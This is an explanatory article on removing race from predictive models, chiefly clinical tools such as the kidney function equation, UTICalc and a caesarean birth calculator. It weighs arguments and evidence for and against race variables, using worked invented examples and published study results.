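# Removing race from predictive algorithms and what it does to racial disparities

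## What it means to remove race from a predictive model

Predictive models estimate how likely a person is to have a disease, repay a loan or commit another offence, and hospitals, lenders and courts act on the estimates. Some of these models use the person's recorded race. Several well-known American medical tools did so openly for years. Since 2020, hospitals and medical societies have removed race from a number of them, largely in the hope of narrowing racial gaps in diagnosis and treatment. Whether the gaps do narrow is disputed, partly because people use "removing race" to mean several different changes to a model. Most of the evidence on results is medical and American, and it may not hold for lending or criminal justice, where the decisions and the law differ.

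### A screening model with numbers

Suppose a health system cannot offer a screening test to everyone and builds a model to decide whom to invite. Its developers gather the records of past patients. Each record contains inputs, such as age, smoking and family history, and a label, which is whether the patient turned out to have the disease. A statistical procedure finds the formula that best predicts the label from the inputs. For a new patient, the formula gives a score, here the estimated probability of disease. Someone must then choose a decision threshold, say 5 percent, and the health system invites everyone who scores above it.

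Clinicians use UTICalc to estimate the chance that a feverish child under two has a urinary tract infection. Getting a prompt urine sample from a child that young takes a catheter, so doctors want to estimate the risk first. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2018 version had five yes-or-no inputs: age under 12 months, sex (with uncircumcised boys grouped with girls), whether the child was Black, fever above 39°C, and whether the fever had another apparent source. An estimated risk of 2 percent or more called for a catheter. At that threshold, the model flagged about 95 of every 100 children who had an infection but cleared only about 35 of every 100 who did not. The low threshold therefore missed few infections but led to many unnecessary catheters.

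A model's sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags. Its calibration is how closely predicted risk matches observed risk, so 10 percent of the people with a score of 10 percent should have the disease. An auditor can calculate both for each racial group. Here are invented counts for the screening model, with 1,000 people in each of two groups and a threshold of 5 percent.

| Group | Score | People | Have the disease | Invited |
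|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 500 | 50 | yes |
| A | 1% | 500 | 5 | no |
| B | 10% | 200 | 20 | yes |
| B | 1% | 800 | 8 | no |

The scores are calibrated in both groups, but sensitivity is 91 percent in group A (50 of 55 cases) and 71 percent in group B (20 of 28). Sensitivity is lower in group B because a larger share of its cases occur among people whose inputs look low-risk, so they fall below the threshold.

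If 32 of the 800 low-scoring people in group B had the disease instead of 8, their real risk would be 4 percent, but the model would still put it at 1 percent. Calibration would fail for group B, and sensitivity there would drop to 20 out of 52, or 38 percent. Both versions show a gap in sensitivity, but the scores are wrong only in the altered one. Calibration in both groups means that P(Y = 1 | score = v, group = g) = v for every score v and each group g, where Y = 1 means that the person has the outcome. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (Höltgen and Oliver, 2025) points out that the average score in each group then equals that group's rate of the outcome in the data, which in the table is 5.5 percent for group A and 2.8 percent for group B. A calibrated model therefore reproduces, on average, any difference between groups in the label,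 whether or not that difference is accurate.

### Five places where race can enter

The 2018 UTICalc used race as an input. The model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total z into a probability with the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A race variable adds the same amount to the total for every member of the group, but its effect on the probability depends on the person's other inputs. A coefficient of about −0.69, which halves the odds, moves one patient from 50 percent to 33 percent and another from 3 percent to 1.5 percent. Under a 2 percent threshold, only the smaller shift changes the decision. UTICalc's developers evidently saw the problem, since in 2020 they kept the race variable but added an alert for patients whose positive result depended on it.

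A race correction changes a measurement, often before any model uses it. Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, give the best-known case, a kidney function formula that raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16 percent. They also trace the adjustment in the software of spirometers, which measure lung capacity, to a 1974 comparison of Black and white asbestos workers that found a 13 percent difference and did not account for the workers' social and environmental circumstances. The correction remains in the measurement wherever it is used later, so a model with no race variable still uses race indirectly if it takes the corrected kidney value as an input.

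Developers can also fit a separate model for each group, as they did with the 2012 lung function equations, which set different expected values by race. Another option is to use the same measure for everyone but vary the threshold. The American Diabetes Association, for example, recommends diabetes screening for Asian Americans from a body mass index of 23, lower than for other adults. Separate models require a person's race at the time of scoring, just as models with a race variable do. The *Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension*, an appraisal tool commissioned by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, therefore classifies both as "race-aware". A race-blind model does not receive race as an input, even if race can be inferred from its other inputs.

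Some methods use race only during training. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call these methods disparate learning processes. The training procedure receives inputs, labels and race, and might, for example, penalise any formula that selects one group far more often than the other. The finished formula uses only the inputs.

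Finally, race can be used to check a model's results. Anderson and colleagues grouped children as Black or non-Black to compare the old UTICalc with its 2022 successor, which has no race variable. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) noted in *Fairness Through Awareness* that an auditor can test a model for fairness using data the model never receives.

Removing race can mean ending any one of these practices while keeping the others. Most disputes concern race variables and race corrections. Even some critics of both support checking. *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, a brief from the US health policy research organisation KFF, warns that race-based calculators may worsen disparities, and also asks for more complete race data so that health systems can find those disparities.

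Developers who remove race from a model must also decide what, if anything, replaces it. The 2022 UTICalc has two new inputs, a history of urinary infection and a fever of 48 hours or more. *Reconsidering Race in Clinical Algorithms*, the Council of Medical Specialty Societies' report of a 2023 meeting, describes a postpartum depression model that needed no new inputs because it performed equally well after a researcher removed race. At that meeting, Neil Powe, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, presented five ways to remove race from the kidney equation, including giving everyone the value for non-Black patients, blending the groups' coefficients, and switching to a different blood marker. Each method could give the same patient a different kidney estimate.

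### What a race category records

The race variable in a model is a category that somebody ticked on a form or typed into a record. KFF describes race as a socio-political system of classification, and reports that electronic health records often disagree with how patients identify themselves, most of all for people who identify as Hispanic. The categories also differ between tools. UTICalc divided children into Black and non-Black, a calculator for the chance of a vaginal birth after a caesarean had separate adjustments for Black and Hispanic women, and a guideline on newborn jaundice singled out East Asian babies.

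How closely race reflects biology is contested. KFF cites genetic studies that found more variation within racial groups than between them, and the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine have recommended against using race as a proxy for human genetic variation. A professional organisation whose comments appear in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* holds that people cluster genetically into continental groups that match the usual racial categories, though it concedes that the links to common diseases hold only on average, with gradations from patient to patient. These claims are partly compatible, because group averages can differ even when race is a poor guide to any one person. The practical disagreement is over whether the average is worth using when nothing better is available.

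Race also stands in for much that is not biological. The Council of Medical Specialty Societies lists skin colour, muscle mass, physical function, geographic origin, accumulated experience of racism, income, education and housing among the things race has represented in clinical tools. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) gives an example from lending. A bank would like to know whether an applicant's family could help with the mortgage if the applicant lost their job, but it cannot observe this. If family support correlates with ethnicity, using ethnicity will improve the bank's predictions but will still be illegal.

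The coefficient on a race variable combines the effects of ancestry, income, exposure to hazards, access to care and discrimination, in proportions that can't be determined from the coefficient alone. If those proportions differ in another city or decade, the coefficient can be wrong there. Measuring the causes directly sometimes solves this problem. Many people of sub-Saharan African or Arabian descent have a harmless gene variant associated with low counts of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, and doctors used to investigate these low counts at length. A test can now identify the variant, though the recommendation to use it before other investigations still selects patients by ancestry. Social causes are harder to measure, because clinicians often have no information on a patient's income or housing when they run the calculation.

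### Fairness through unawareness

Computer scientists use the term "fairness through unawareness" for the idea that a model is fair if its inputs exclude protected attributes, the traits such as race and sex that anti-discrimination law covers. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) defines this formally, with A as the protected attributes and X as everything else, so that any rule that computes its prediction from X alone qualifies. The definition is very easy to verify and satisfy because it restricts only the inputs and sets no condition on calibration, sensitivity or who is invited for screening.

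Early technical papers mainly raised the idea in order to refute it. In *Discrimination-aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) studied rules that software extracts from past records for decisions such as credit approval. They showed that removing the discriminatory attributes does not guarantee a fair result when other background knowledge is available. They formalised this pattern as redlining, the refusal of financial services to whole neighbourhoods, generally because the residents are poor or people of colour. Kamiran and Calders used the term "redlining effect" for discrimination that can remain after the sensitive attribute is removed.

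Dwork and colleagues called the idea "fairness through blindness" and dealt with it in an appendix titled "Catalog of Evils". Their objection was that other data can carry the same information as the deleted field (redundant encoding), so a test on those data is in practice a test for group membership. They argued that months of online activity will very likely reveal a person's group, whether or not anyone intends it. They proposed instead to treat similar people similarly, according to a measure of similarity that is public and open to argument. By 2016 the present name was in use, and *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) credited the 2008 paper with the objection.

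Höltgen and Oliver still offer a qualified defense of unawareness. They accept that leaving out a protected attribute is generally not sufficient to prevent discrimination, but they show cases in which it narrows the gap between groups with almost no loss of accuracy, and they want developers who include such an attribute to justify it. Redundant encoding does not refute this position, because Höltgen and Oliver do not claim that unawareness guarantees a model free of discrimination.

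### Where race was in use, and three positions on it

Race variables and corrections were most visible in medicine, where KFF's list of examples includes cardiology, lung and kidney medicine, obstetrics, paediatrics and diabetes care. Even there, only a minority of tools used them. *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development* (Obra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined all 690 tools available in March 2023 on MDCalc, a website many clinicians use for such calculations, and found race or ethnicity among the inputs of 13. In lending, a 1974 US statute forbids creditors to discriminate by race in any part of a credit transaction, and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids racial discrimination in employment decisions. *Predictably unequal* offers a reason why medicine might differ from these fields. Every candidate wants a loan, release from jail or a donor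 organ, so a race variable moves people up or down a queue, whereas a patient deciding whether to take a statin wants only the most accurate estimate. The paper argues that doctors' reluctance to use race comes largely from applying the worry about queues to decisions like the one about statins.

*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* reports no consensus in medicine on whether prediction models should use race, and three positions recur. Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, are among those who would remove it. They argue that using race as a proxy for biology has led to unjust and harmful treatment, and that tools should account for racism and social conditions instead. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*,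 are among those who would keep race as an input. They argue that when the other inputs are less reliable for one group, a race variable can correct for the difference. In a middle position, developers can use race to build and check the model, but the finished model scores people without it.

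## The case for removing race

Medical students and other health workers began asking hospitals to stop adjusting kidney estimates by race in about 2017, and by the autumn of 2020 half a dozen institutions had done so. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) extended the criticism to other areas of medicine. They listed 13 tools that adjusted for race and proposed that doctors ask three questions about each adjustment: whether robust evidence supports it, whether a plausible causal mechanism explains it, and whether using it would relieve or worsen health inequities. Under their proposal, doctors could keep an adjustment that passed all three tests.

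Cerdeña, Plaisime and Tsai (2020), in *From race-based to race-conscious medicine*, hold that doctors should never infer anything about how a patient's body works from the patient's race. The legal scholar Dorothy Roberts takes much the same view in *Abolish race correction* (2021). In 2021 the New York City health department founded the Coalition to End Racism in Clinical Algorithms (CERCA), whose member hospitals promise to drop at least one of three race-adjusted tools. Morse, Goldsack and Heavener, in *Improving patient outcomes*, describe a partnership to spread the change nationally.

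Neil Powe, who set out ways to remove race from the kidney equation, supports removal more cautiously. In his Viewpoint article *Black Kidney Function Matters* (2020), he calls for new estimating tools that are equally precise but don't use race. In a lecture that autumn, *Race and Kidney Function* (2020), he called eliminating race "a worthy aspiration" but warned that some methods of doing so could do more harm than good.

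None of these writers wants medicine to stop recording race. Vyas and colleagues object to using race in tools that guide doctors' decisions, but defend its use in statistics on who is ill. Cerdeña and colleagues want doctors to use race to ask patients about discrimination.

### How creatinine became a kidney estimate

All of them cite the kidney equation, which estimates the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the rate at which the kidneys clear waste from the blood. Healthy young adults have a GFR above 90 millilitres a minute, and below 15 the kidneys have failed. Measuring GFR directly means injecting a tracer and tracking how fast it disappears, which is slow and expensive. Laboratories therefore estimate it from creatinine, a product of muscle breakdown that the kidneys remove.

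When a person's creatinine level is steady, the body removes creatinine as fast as it produces it. The amount removed each minute is roughly GFR multiplied by the concentration in the blood, so GFR is roughly production divided by concentration. The laboratory can measure concentration but not production. If two people have equally good kidneys but one produces more creatinine, that person will have a higher level, and an equation that ignores the difference in production will underestimate that person's GFR. The equations included age, sex, and race as rough guides to production.

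The 2009 equation came from 10 pooled studies with 8,254 participants, each of whom had both a creatinine test and a directly measured GFR. Of these, 2,601 were Black. At the same creatinine, age and sex, the Black participants' measured GFR was about 16 percent higher on average, and the researchers wrote that difference into the formula:

eGFR = 141 × min(S/κ, 1)^α × max(S/κ, 1)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age × 1.018 (if female) × 1.159 (if Black)

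Here eGFR is the estimated rate, S is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. In anyone with failing kidneys, S is larger than κ, so the "min" term equals 1 and has no effect. For a 59-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5, the formula gives 18.0 if the laboratory records him as non-Black and 20.9 (18.0 × 1.159) if it records him as Black.

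The three-point difference affected when each man began to build up waiting time, which counts heavily in deciding who is offered a kidney. According to the US transplant network (OPTN 2022), an adult could join the kidney waiting list at any GFR, but waiting time began only when the GFR was 20 or lower, or on starting dialysis. The man with a GFR of 18.0 qualified that day. The Black man, at 20.9, had to wait until his creatinine rose to about 3.6, whereas a non-Black man of his age qualified at about 3.2. OPTN cites a study of one patient registry in which dropping the multiplier would have moved 64 Black patients, about 3 percent, from above 20 to 20 or below. It would also have put a third of the Black patients who already had a kidney diagnosis into a more severe stage.

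Whether the delay was an error depends on the patient's true GFR, and 18.0 is also an estimate. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, compared both versions of the equation with direct measurements in Black patients whose measured GFR was between 15 and 45. Measured GFR averaged 31.8, while the equation's estimates averaged 34.9 with the multiplier and 30.1 without it. The estimate without the multiplier was closer, though a multiplier of about 1.06 would have matched the measured average. The critics were right that 1.159 was too large for this group, but removing it made kidney function look slightly worse than it was.

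### Race as a stand-in for biology

The developers of the kidney equations attributed the gap in creatinine to Black people having more muscle. Critics reply that race is a poor measure of a person's muscle mass. Vyas and colleagues argue more generally that most race corrections assume, often without saying so, that genetic differences follow racial lines, which they think is very rarely true. They note that the developers of a kidney stone score gave non-Black patients 3 extra points out of a possible 13 without suggesting why Black patients would have fewer stones, and that a later study found that race did not predict stones.

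Racial categories are hard to apply to some patients. Vyas and colleagues ask whether a doctor should apply both the Black and the Hispanic adjustment in the caesarean calculator to a Dominican patient who identifies as both, and which kidney value to use for someone with a white mother and a Black father. The guidelines do not cover either case. Roberts describes her daughter's laboratory report, which listed two kidney results, one for African Americans and one for everyone else. Both identify as Black, but Roberts's paternal grandparents were white immigrants from Wales and Germany.

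Cerdeña and colleagues propose measuring the traits that race stands in for. To estimate kidney function, they recommend cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle mass than creatinine does. For diabetes screening, they would replace the lower weight cut-off for Asian patients with measures of body fat. East Asian patients currently start one blood-platelet drug at half dose, and they would instead start all patients at the same dose and adjust it to each patient's response.

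The biological objection to using race is strongest where a direct measurement can replace it. Where none exists, race can still improve a prediction despite being a poor guide to genes, because prediction requires only an average association, not an explanation for it. The association in the kidney data was real, at least in the United States. Nguyen and Bandaru (2025) argue in *Importance of Creatinine Generation Rate in Estimating Glomerular Filtration Rate* that ignoring this association makes estimates for Black patients less accurate, whatever its cause.

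The cause of the difference in creatinine between Black patients and others remains unsettled. *Estimated glomerular filtration rate equations in people of self-reported black ethnicity*, a British study, cites American research in which the bias tied to ethnicity fell from 20 percent to 3.3 percent once the researchers included body composition. That suggests race was a proxy for body composition, which a clinic could measure. But Powe cites a study of 3,009 dialysis patients in which Black patients averaged 11.7 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre, against 10.0 for others, even after the researchers adjusted for weight, nutrition and an electrical measure of body composition. He also cites a Brazilian study that found no difference in creatinine between racial groups, so an American multiplier may not apply in other countries.

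*Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, which defends the multiplier, counted fifty reviews, editorials and commentaries that argued for abolishing it, many because race is a social construct. Race is a social construct, but social facts can still predict health, as income does. However, if race is a social construct, 1.159 does not describe a property of Black bodies, so the multiplier fails the second of Vyas and colleagues' questions, which asks for a plausible causal mechanism. Economists such as Charles Manski reply that a forecast has to be accurate but doesn't need a mechanism.

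### Turning a disparity into a rule

If Black patients have had worse results from a treatment because hospitals gave them worse care, a regression on those records will give Black race a negative coefficient. A doctor who consults the model then sees a lower chance of success for a Black patient and is less likely to offer the treatment. The past disparity helps cause new ones, but to the doctor it looks like a feature of the patient. Vyas and colleagues call this the risk of "baking inequity into the system".

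The clearest case for removing race is the calculator that estimates the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean. It subtracted 0.671 from the score for Black women and 0.680 for Hispanic women, about three-quarters of what a previous vaginal birth added (0.888). The NYC Health Department's *Coalition to End Racism in Clinical Algorithms (CERCA) Inaugural Report* (2022) compares three women of the same age, weight and obstetric history. The calculator gave the white woman an 88 percent chance of success and the Black and Hispanic women 79 percent. Being married and having private insurance were also associated with success in the data behind the calculator, but the developers left both out and kept race. The department's *NYC Coalition to End Racism in Clinical Algorithms (CERCA) Program Evaluation* (2025) reports that about one in five nurse-midwives surveyed said the calculator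 was used to discourage or stop women from attempting a vaginal birth. In 2021 the developers replaced it with a version that uses treatment for high blood pressure instead of race and still predicts accurately.

Vyas and colleagues suspect similar harm elsewhere.

| Tool | Effect of the race variable | Feared result |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure risk score | Adds 3 points for non-Black patients, so Black patients appear safer | Black patients get less specialist care |
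| Heart surgery calculator | Raises a low-risk patient's chance of death from 0.492% to 0.586% if Black | Surgeons steer Black patients away from surgery |
| Kidney donor index | Predicts more failures for kidneys from Black donors | Fewer kidneys for Black patients, who often receive them |
| US fracture calculator | Multiplies Black women's risk by 0.43 | Treatment for weak bones comes late |

The heart failure score makes Black patients look too healthy and the surgical score makes them look too sick. "Hidden in Plain Sight" (2020) expects both errors to reduce the care they get. Both can do so, because a high score gets a heart failure patient more care but can lead a surgeon to refuse to operate. A race coefficient alone therefore doesn't show whether it does harm. That depends on what doctors do with the score, and the paper relies mostly on guesses about this. It cites a Boston hospital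 where Black and Latino patients with heart failure were less likely than white patients to be admitted to the cardiology ward, but that does not show that the score was the reason.

Some race variables lead to more care for Black patients. The older equations for heart disease estimated a higher risk for them, which led to more recommendations for statins. Cerdeña and colleagues object to this use of race too, because more patients would suffer side effects such as muscle damage. This objection is weaker, since everyone who takes a statin runs that risk, and it is worth running if the estimate of heart disease risk is right.

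Powe used historical data to test whether the kidney multiplier caused the racial gap in transplant listing. If it had, the gap should have appeared or widened after laboratories adopted it. But the gap already existed in 1988–1992, before the first equation with a race term came out in 1999, and the share of Black patients who reached the list within a year of kidney failure did not fall afterwards. Between 1995 and 1998, 45 percent of Black men starting dialysis had first seen a kidney specialist within the previous four months, compared with 25 percent of white men. Powe also points to a benefit of the race term. When US regulators told doctors to prescribe the diabetes drug metformin by estimated GFR, with the race term, instead of by raw creatinine, the prescription rate for Black patients with moderately reduced kidney function rose from 0.65 to 0.90 times the white rate.

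These figures are good evidence that the multiplier did not create the disparity, but weaker evidence that it did no harm. Someone who should have joined the list two years before kidney failure but joined only a month before it still counts as listed within the year, despite losing almost two years of waiting time. The NYC Health Department cites a national estimate that dropping the multiplier from the older equation could make 31,000 more Black Americans eligible for transplant evaluation. Laboratories have since moved to an equation without race, and supporters credit the change with earlier access to transplants.

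Concern about disparities is therefore a reason to remove a race variable when both its coefficient reflects past treatment or some other cause that could change, and the score leads doctors to withhold something useful. The same concern applies to models that don't use race, where there is no race variable to remove. Vyas and colleagues criticise COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending for American courts, because it scores Black defendants higher through factors that correlate with race. They make a similar criticism of a hospital tool whose label, past spending, was a poor proxy for need.

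### Scoring a person by group averages

Roberts cares less about accuracy than about doctors treating patients "as equal human beings". Doctors had told her that race was only one part of a nuanced judgement, but she answers that the kidney adjustment was automatic and applied to every Black patient alike. The NYC Health Department's evaluation also calls medical decisions based on race "unjust" and scientifically unsound. On this view, patients have a claim to be judged on their own blood, lungs or memory, and a race multiplier violates that claim however accurately researchers estimated it.

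Adjusting test scores for race can make it harder for Black people to get compensation. After retired players brought a class action against the National Football League over brain damage, the settlement used cognitive tests to decide who was impaired enough to be paid. The tests were "race-normed", meaning that examiners compared a Black player's score with a separate average for Black people. With invented numbers, suppose that a player counts as impaired if he scores at least 1.5 standard deviations below the average for his race, that the standard deviation is 10 points, and that the average is 50 for white men and 44 for Black men. A white player who scores 34 is 1.6 standard deviations below average and qualifies, while a Black player with the same score is only 1.0 below and does not. The NYC Health Department's 2022 report says that Black players had payments reduced, refused or delayed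 as a result, and that the league apologised after a public outcry and stopped using the norms.

In Baltimore in the late 1990s, lawyers for an asbestos manufacturer argued that several Black workers should be left out of a compensation claim because their lung function was normal for their race. The judge agreed. A later simulation estimated that adjusting lung function for race cuts the share of Black workers who qualify for compensation by 13 percent.

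In both cases the question was how much function a particular man had lost. Nobody had tested him when he was healthy, so a racial average replaced his own baseline. His schooling or an old work record would have been a better substitute. But race-based norms could protect a patient in a memory clinic. If average scores differ by race because of schooling, a single standard will misdiagnose more healthy Black people with dementia, so removing race would harm them.

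Defenders of race variables answer that every prediction relies on group averages. The kidney equation gives a 59-year-old the average decline for his age, however much his own kidneys have declined. Without race, the estimate is still a group average, but for a larger group, or sometimes for one the patient doesn't belong to. If a laboratory deletes only the 1.159 race multiplier from the 2009 equation, Black patients receive the average for non-Black participants. Powe calls this discriminatory because it discards the contribution of 2,601 Black research subjects.

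This answer is correct but incomplete, so opponents of using race need to explain why race differs from other groupings. The NYC Health Department says that age and height are biological and race is not, but that distinction is not enough on its own. LaShyra Nolen, a hospital doctor writing in Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments*, praises the new heart disease equations, called PREVENT, for including a patient's zip code, which is no more biological than race. A better reply is that everyone who lives long enough passes through each age, so a rule about age treats people alike over a lifetime, while a rule about race does not. But the same objection applies to sex, which the kidney equation still uses.

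The last argument is historical. Roberts argues that Europeans and Americans invented racial categories to rank people, and that doctors' good intentions do not change what the categories are for. This is the only one of the four arguments that gives a reason to reject every race variable, including one that passes all the statistical tests. It is also the hardest to defend to a patient whose own care would be better with the variable. Roberts does not rely on history alone. She also argues from results, saying that the harms of race correction outweigh any precision it brings.

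### What patients and students learn from it

Nolen describes reaching the end of a careful visit and finding a question on her screen: "Black, White, or other?" The older heart disease calculator required an answer, so she had to ask or guess. Roberts's daughter saw on a printed test result that her kidney function was interpreted according to her race. Critics say such moments damage trust and teach doctors and patients that races are biological categories.

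Cerdeña and colleagues write that medical students learn race as a risk factor without learning about the housing, income or discrimination behind it. In *Misrepresenting Race* (2021), Amutah, Greenidge and colleagues also hold medical schools partly responsible for spreading bias. The best evidence comes from a 2016 experiment with medical students and trainee doctors, some of whom believed that Black people have thicker skin or less sensitive nerve endings. Cerdeña and colleagues report that students with these beliefs rated Black patients' pain lower in mock cases and recommended less accurate treatment.

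The experiment found an association between false beliefs about race and worse care, but it does not show that calculators cause those beliefs. Students could pick them up from lectures, supervisors or the wider culture. Advocates base their claims about trust on their own experience, not on measurements. The harm is plausible, but its size is unknown, so it is hard to weigh against a known gain in accuracy.

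This objection also depends on people seeing the race variable. Powe describes one proposal for laboratories to print both of the old kidney values as an unlabelled range and let doctors judge where each patient falls. The lab report would no longer mention race, but race would still be used to calculate the range. Spirometers similarly had the adjustment built into their software for decades, and patients who did not know about it could not object to it.

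## The case for keeping race as an input

Medical societies have removed race from some of the best-known clinical tools, but *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026) reports that at least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity to make predictions. In *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment* (2022), the economist Charles Manski makes the main argument for keeping race as an input. He argues that doctors make better decisions when they use everything they know about a patient, including race, and that removing it would harm patients of every race.

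### Choosing with and without race

In Manski's model, a doctor decides whether to take an action, such as offering a test, and cares only about the patient's health. The doctor knows some facts about the patient, x, and may also know the patient's race, z. A race-blind model gives P(x), the share of all patients with those facts who develop the disease. A race-aware model gives P(x, z), the share among those who are also of the same race.

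Suppose, using new invented numbers for the screening model, that a test costs $100, counting the patient's time and the risk of a false alarm, and that finding a case is worth $3,333. The test pays for itself when the chance of disease is above 3 percent, because 3 percent of $3,333 is about $100. Of every 100 people with the same inputs, 80 belong to a larger racial group and 20 to a smaller one.

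| Age | Risk, larger group | Risk, smaller group | Race-blind score | Race-blind model invites | Race-aware model invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 2% | 4% | 2.4% | nobody | the 20 |
| 60 | 2.8% | 5% | 3.24% | all 100 | the 20 |

At 55, the race-blind score is the weighted average of the two groups' risks (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4), which is below the threshold, so the smaller group misses a worthwhile test. At 60, the average is above the threshold, and the 80 people in the larger group take a test whose drawbacks slightly outweigh its benefits. Manski can therefore say that every race loses, because each group gets wrong decisions, though at different ages and of different kinds.

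The general result needs only one line of algebra. If b is the value of finding a case and c is the cost of the test, then for any x

average over z of max(b × P(x, z) − c, 0) ≥ max(b × P(x) − c, 0)

On the left, the doctor chooses separately for each racial group, while on the right, the doctor makes one choice for everybody. Choosing separately can't do worse, because the doctor can still make the same choice for both groups. In the example, at age 55, the left side is 0.2 × $33, or about $6.70 per person, and the right side is zero. The two sides are equal whenever the groups' risks are both above or both below the threshold. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, says that achievable welfare "weakly increases" as doctors observe more about their patients, meaning it rises or stays the same.

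The algebra holds for any input z, not only race. Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2023), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, call race "not a particularly special covariate" (a covariate is an input). They reach the same conclusions in a two-period version of the model, in which society can act against the systemic causes of a disease before anyone falls ill.

Manski compares race with family history. A mother's breast cancer raises her daughter's predicted risk partly because they share genes and partly because they lived in similar surroundings. Doctors use family history without knowing how much each factor contributes. He accepts that race could become redundant if doctors could read a patient's DNA and observe the patient's environment, just as scans might one day replace cholesterol tests in predicting heart disease.

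### What the argument takes for granted

The inequality is a theorem, so critics have to show that its assumptions fail in real clinics.

The case for keeping race as an input assumes that the predicted probabilities are accurate, which requires a correct label. Suppose the true risk is 4 percent in both groups, but doctors diagnose only half of the cases in the smaller group. The records will show a rate of 4 percent in the larger group and 2 percent in the smaller one. A race-blind model will score everyone at 3.6 percent, and everyone would be invited. A race-aware model will score the smaller group at 2 percent, and its members would not be invited. Including race does harm here because it lets the model learn the underdiagnosis more precisely.

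Including race is especially risky when a model's target is a doctor's decision. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* warns that a race variable may lead models to underestimate some groups' chance of being admitted from the emergency department, and suggests using race to audit the models instead. Manski, drawing on a guide by the health economist Ziad Obermeyer and others, answers that developers should fix the target and stop worrying about the inputs, since a model with the wrong target will be biased whatever its inputs. That is good advice for developers who can fix the target, but those who can't may do less harm by leaving race out.

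The argument also depends on doctor and patient wanting the same thing. Vyas and colleagues worry that race variables will make health inequities worse, and Manski calls this unfounded if clinicians pursue their patients' well-being. But whether clinicians do so is in dispute. A more accurate caesarean calculator would not have protected women whose clinicians used it to discourage a vaginal birth. Manski agrees that researchers could study how far doctors depart from the ideal, but he expects them to struggle to reach clear conclusions, partly because the other inputs in these tools are also correlated with race.

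Even a doctor who achieves Manski's goal, the best average health given what the doctor knows, may not produce the result society wants. That goal allows groups to receive different treatment and end up with different health. Manski points out that nobody can equalise treatment and health if a treatment works better in one group than another. Someone who cares about the health gap as well as the average can accept the theorem and still prefer another policy.

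Finally, the model does not account for any harm from using race itself. Manski acknowledges that many patients may find the practice offensive, which he attributes to an understandable fear that doctors will misuse the information. He knows of no research on how many Americans object, or on how many objectors would change their minds if the health benefit were large enough. In 2025 he still described the evidence on patients' preferences and the effect on disparities as scant.

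In *Healing the past, reimagining the present, investing in the future*, another health economist, Briggs (2022), replies directly to Manski. He concedes that it is hard to refute the claim that the best decisions use every input associated with the outcome. But he objects that race differs from other inputs because it is a proxy for many other things, more often social than biological, and because neither racial categories nor medicine's use of them is free from bias. A proxy can still predict well, however, and family history is a proxy too. Briggs's point is stronger as a reason to look for what race stands in for. Once a model includes those things, P(x, z) no longer varies with z, and Manski's argument no longer gives a reason to keep race.

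Manski argues that the burden is on people who want to remove race to explain why the social benefit exceeds the harm to patient care. That comparison depends on how large the harm is, and he proves only that the harm is not negative.

### Breast cancer with and without race

The strongest recent evidence of harm from removing race concerns breast cancer. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a group of American mammography registries, publishes a model that estimates a woman's chance of developing advanced breast cancer over six years. Women and their doctors can use it to choose between yearly and two-yearly mammograms and decide whether to add other scans. In *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025) refitted the model without race, using records of 931,186 women aged 40 to 74. They kept the other inputs,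 which were age, family history, earlier biopsies, body mass index and breast density, with separate formulas for women before and after menopause.

The results below are for yearly screening. "Flagged" means that the model put the woman at intermediate or high risk.

| | With race | Without race |
|---|---|---|
| Black women: expected cancers ÷ observed | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Black women: share of advanced cancers flagged | 75.3% | 47.5% |
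| Black women: share of all women flagged | 58.5% | 24.1% |
| Asian women: expected cancers ÷ observed | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| Asian women: share of advanced cancers flagged | 6.1% | 16.7% |
| Asian women: share of all women flagged | 3.4% | 10.2% |

Without race, the model predicted only 61 advanced cancers in Black women for every 100 that occurred (a ratio of 0.61), and it flagged fewer than half of those women instead of three-quarters. Among women screened every two years, the error was smaller but in the same direction (0.74). The method almost guarantees the ratio of 1.00 for the model with race, because a logistic regression with a variable for each racial group matches each group's total in the data used to fit it. The 0.61 is more informative because it shows how much of Black women's higher risk the other inputs fail to capture.

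For Asian women, removing race had the opposite effect. The model overestimated their risk and flagged three times as many of them. Their observed risk was low, about a third of Black women's at each yearly mammogram, and most of the additional women flagged would never have developed an advanced cancer. The model did catch a larger share of their advanced cancers, so Asian women seem to do better without the race variable when judged on sensitivity alone.

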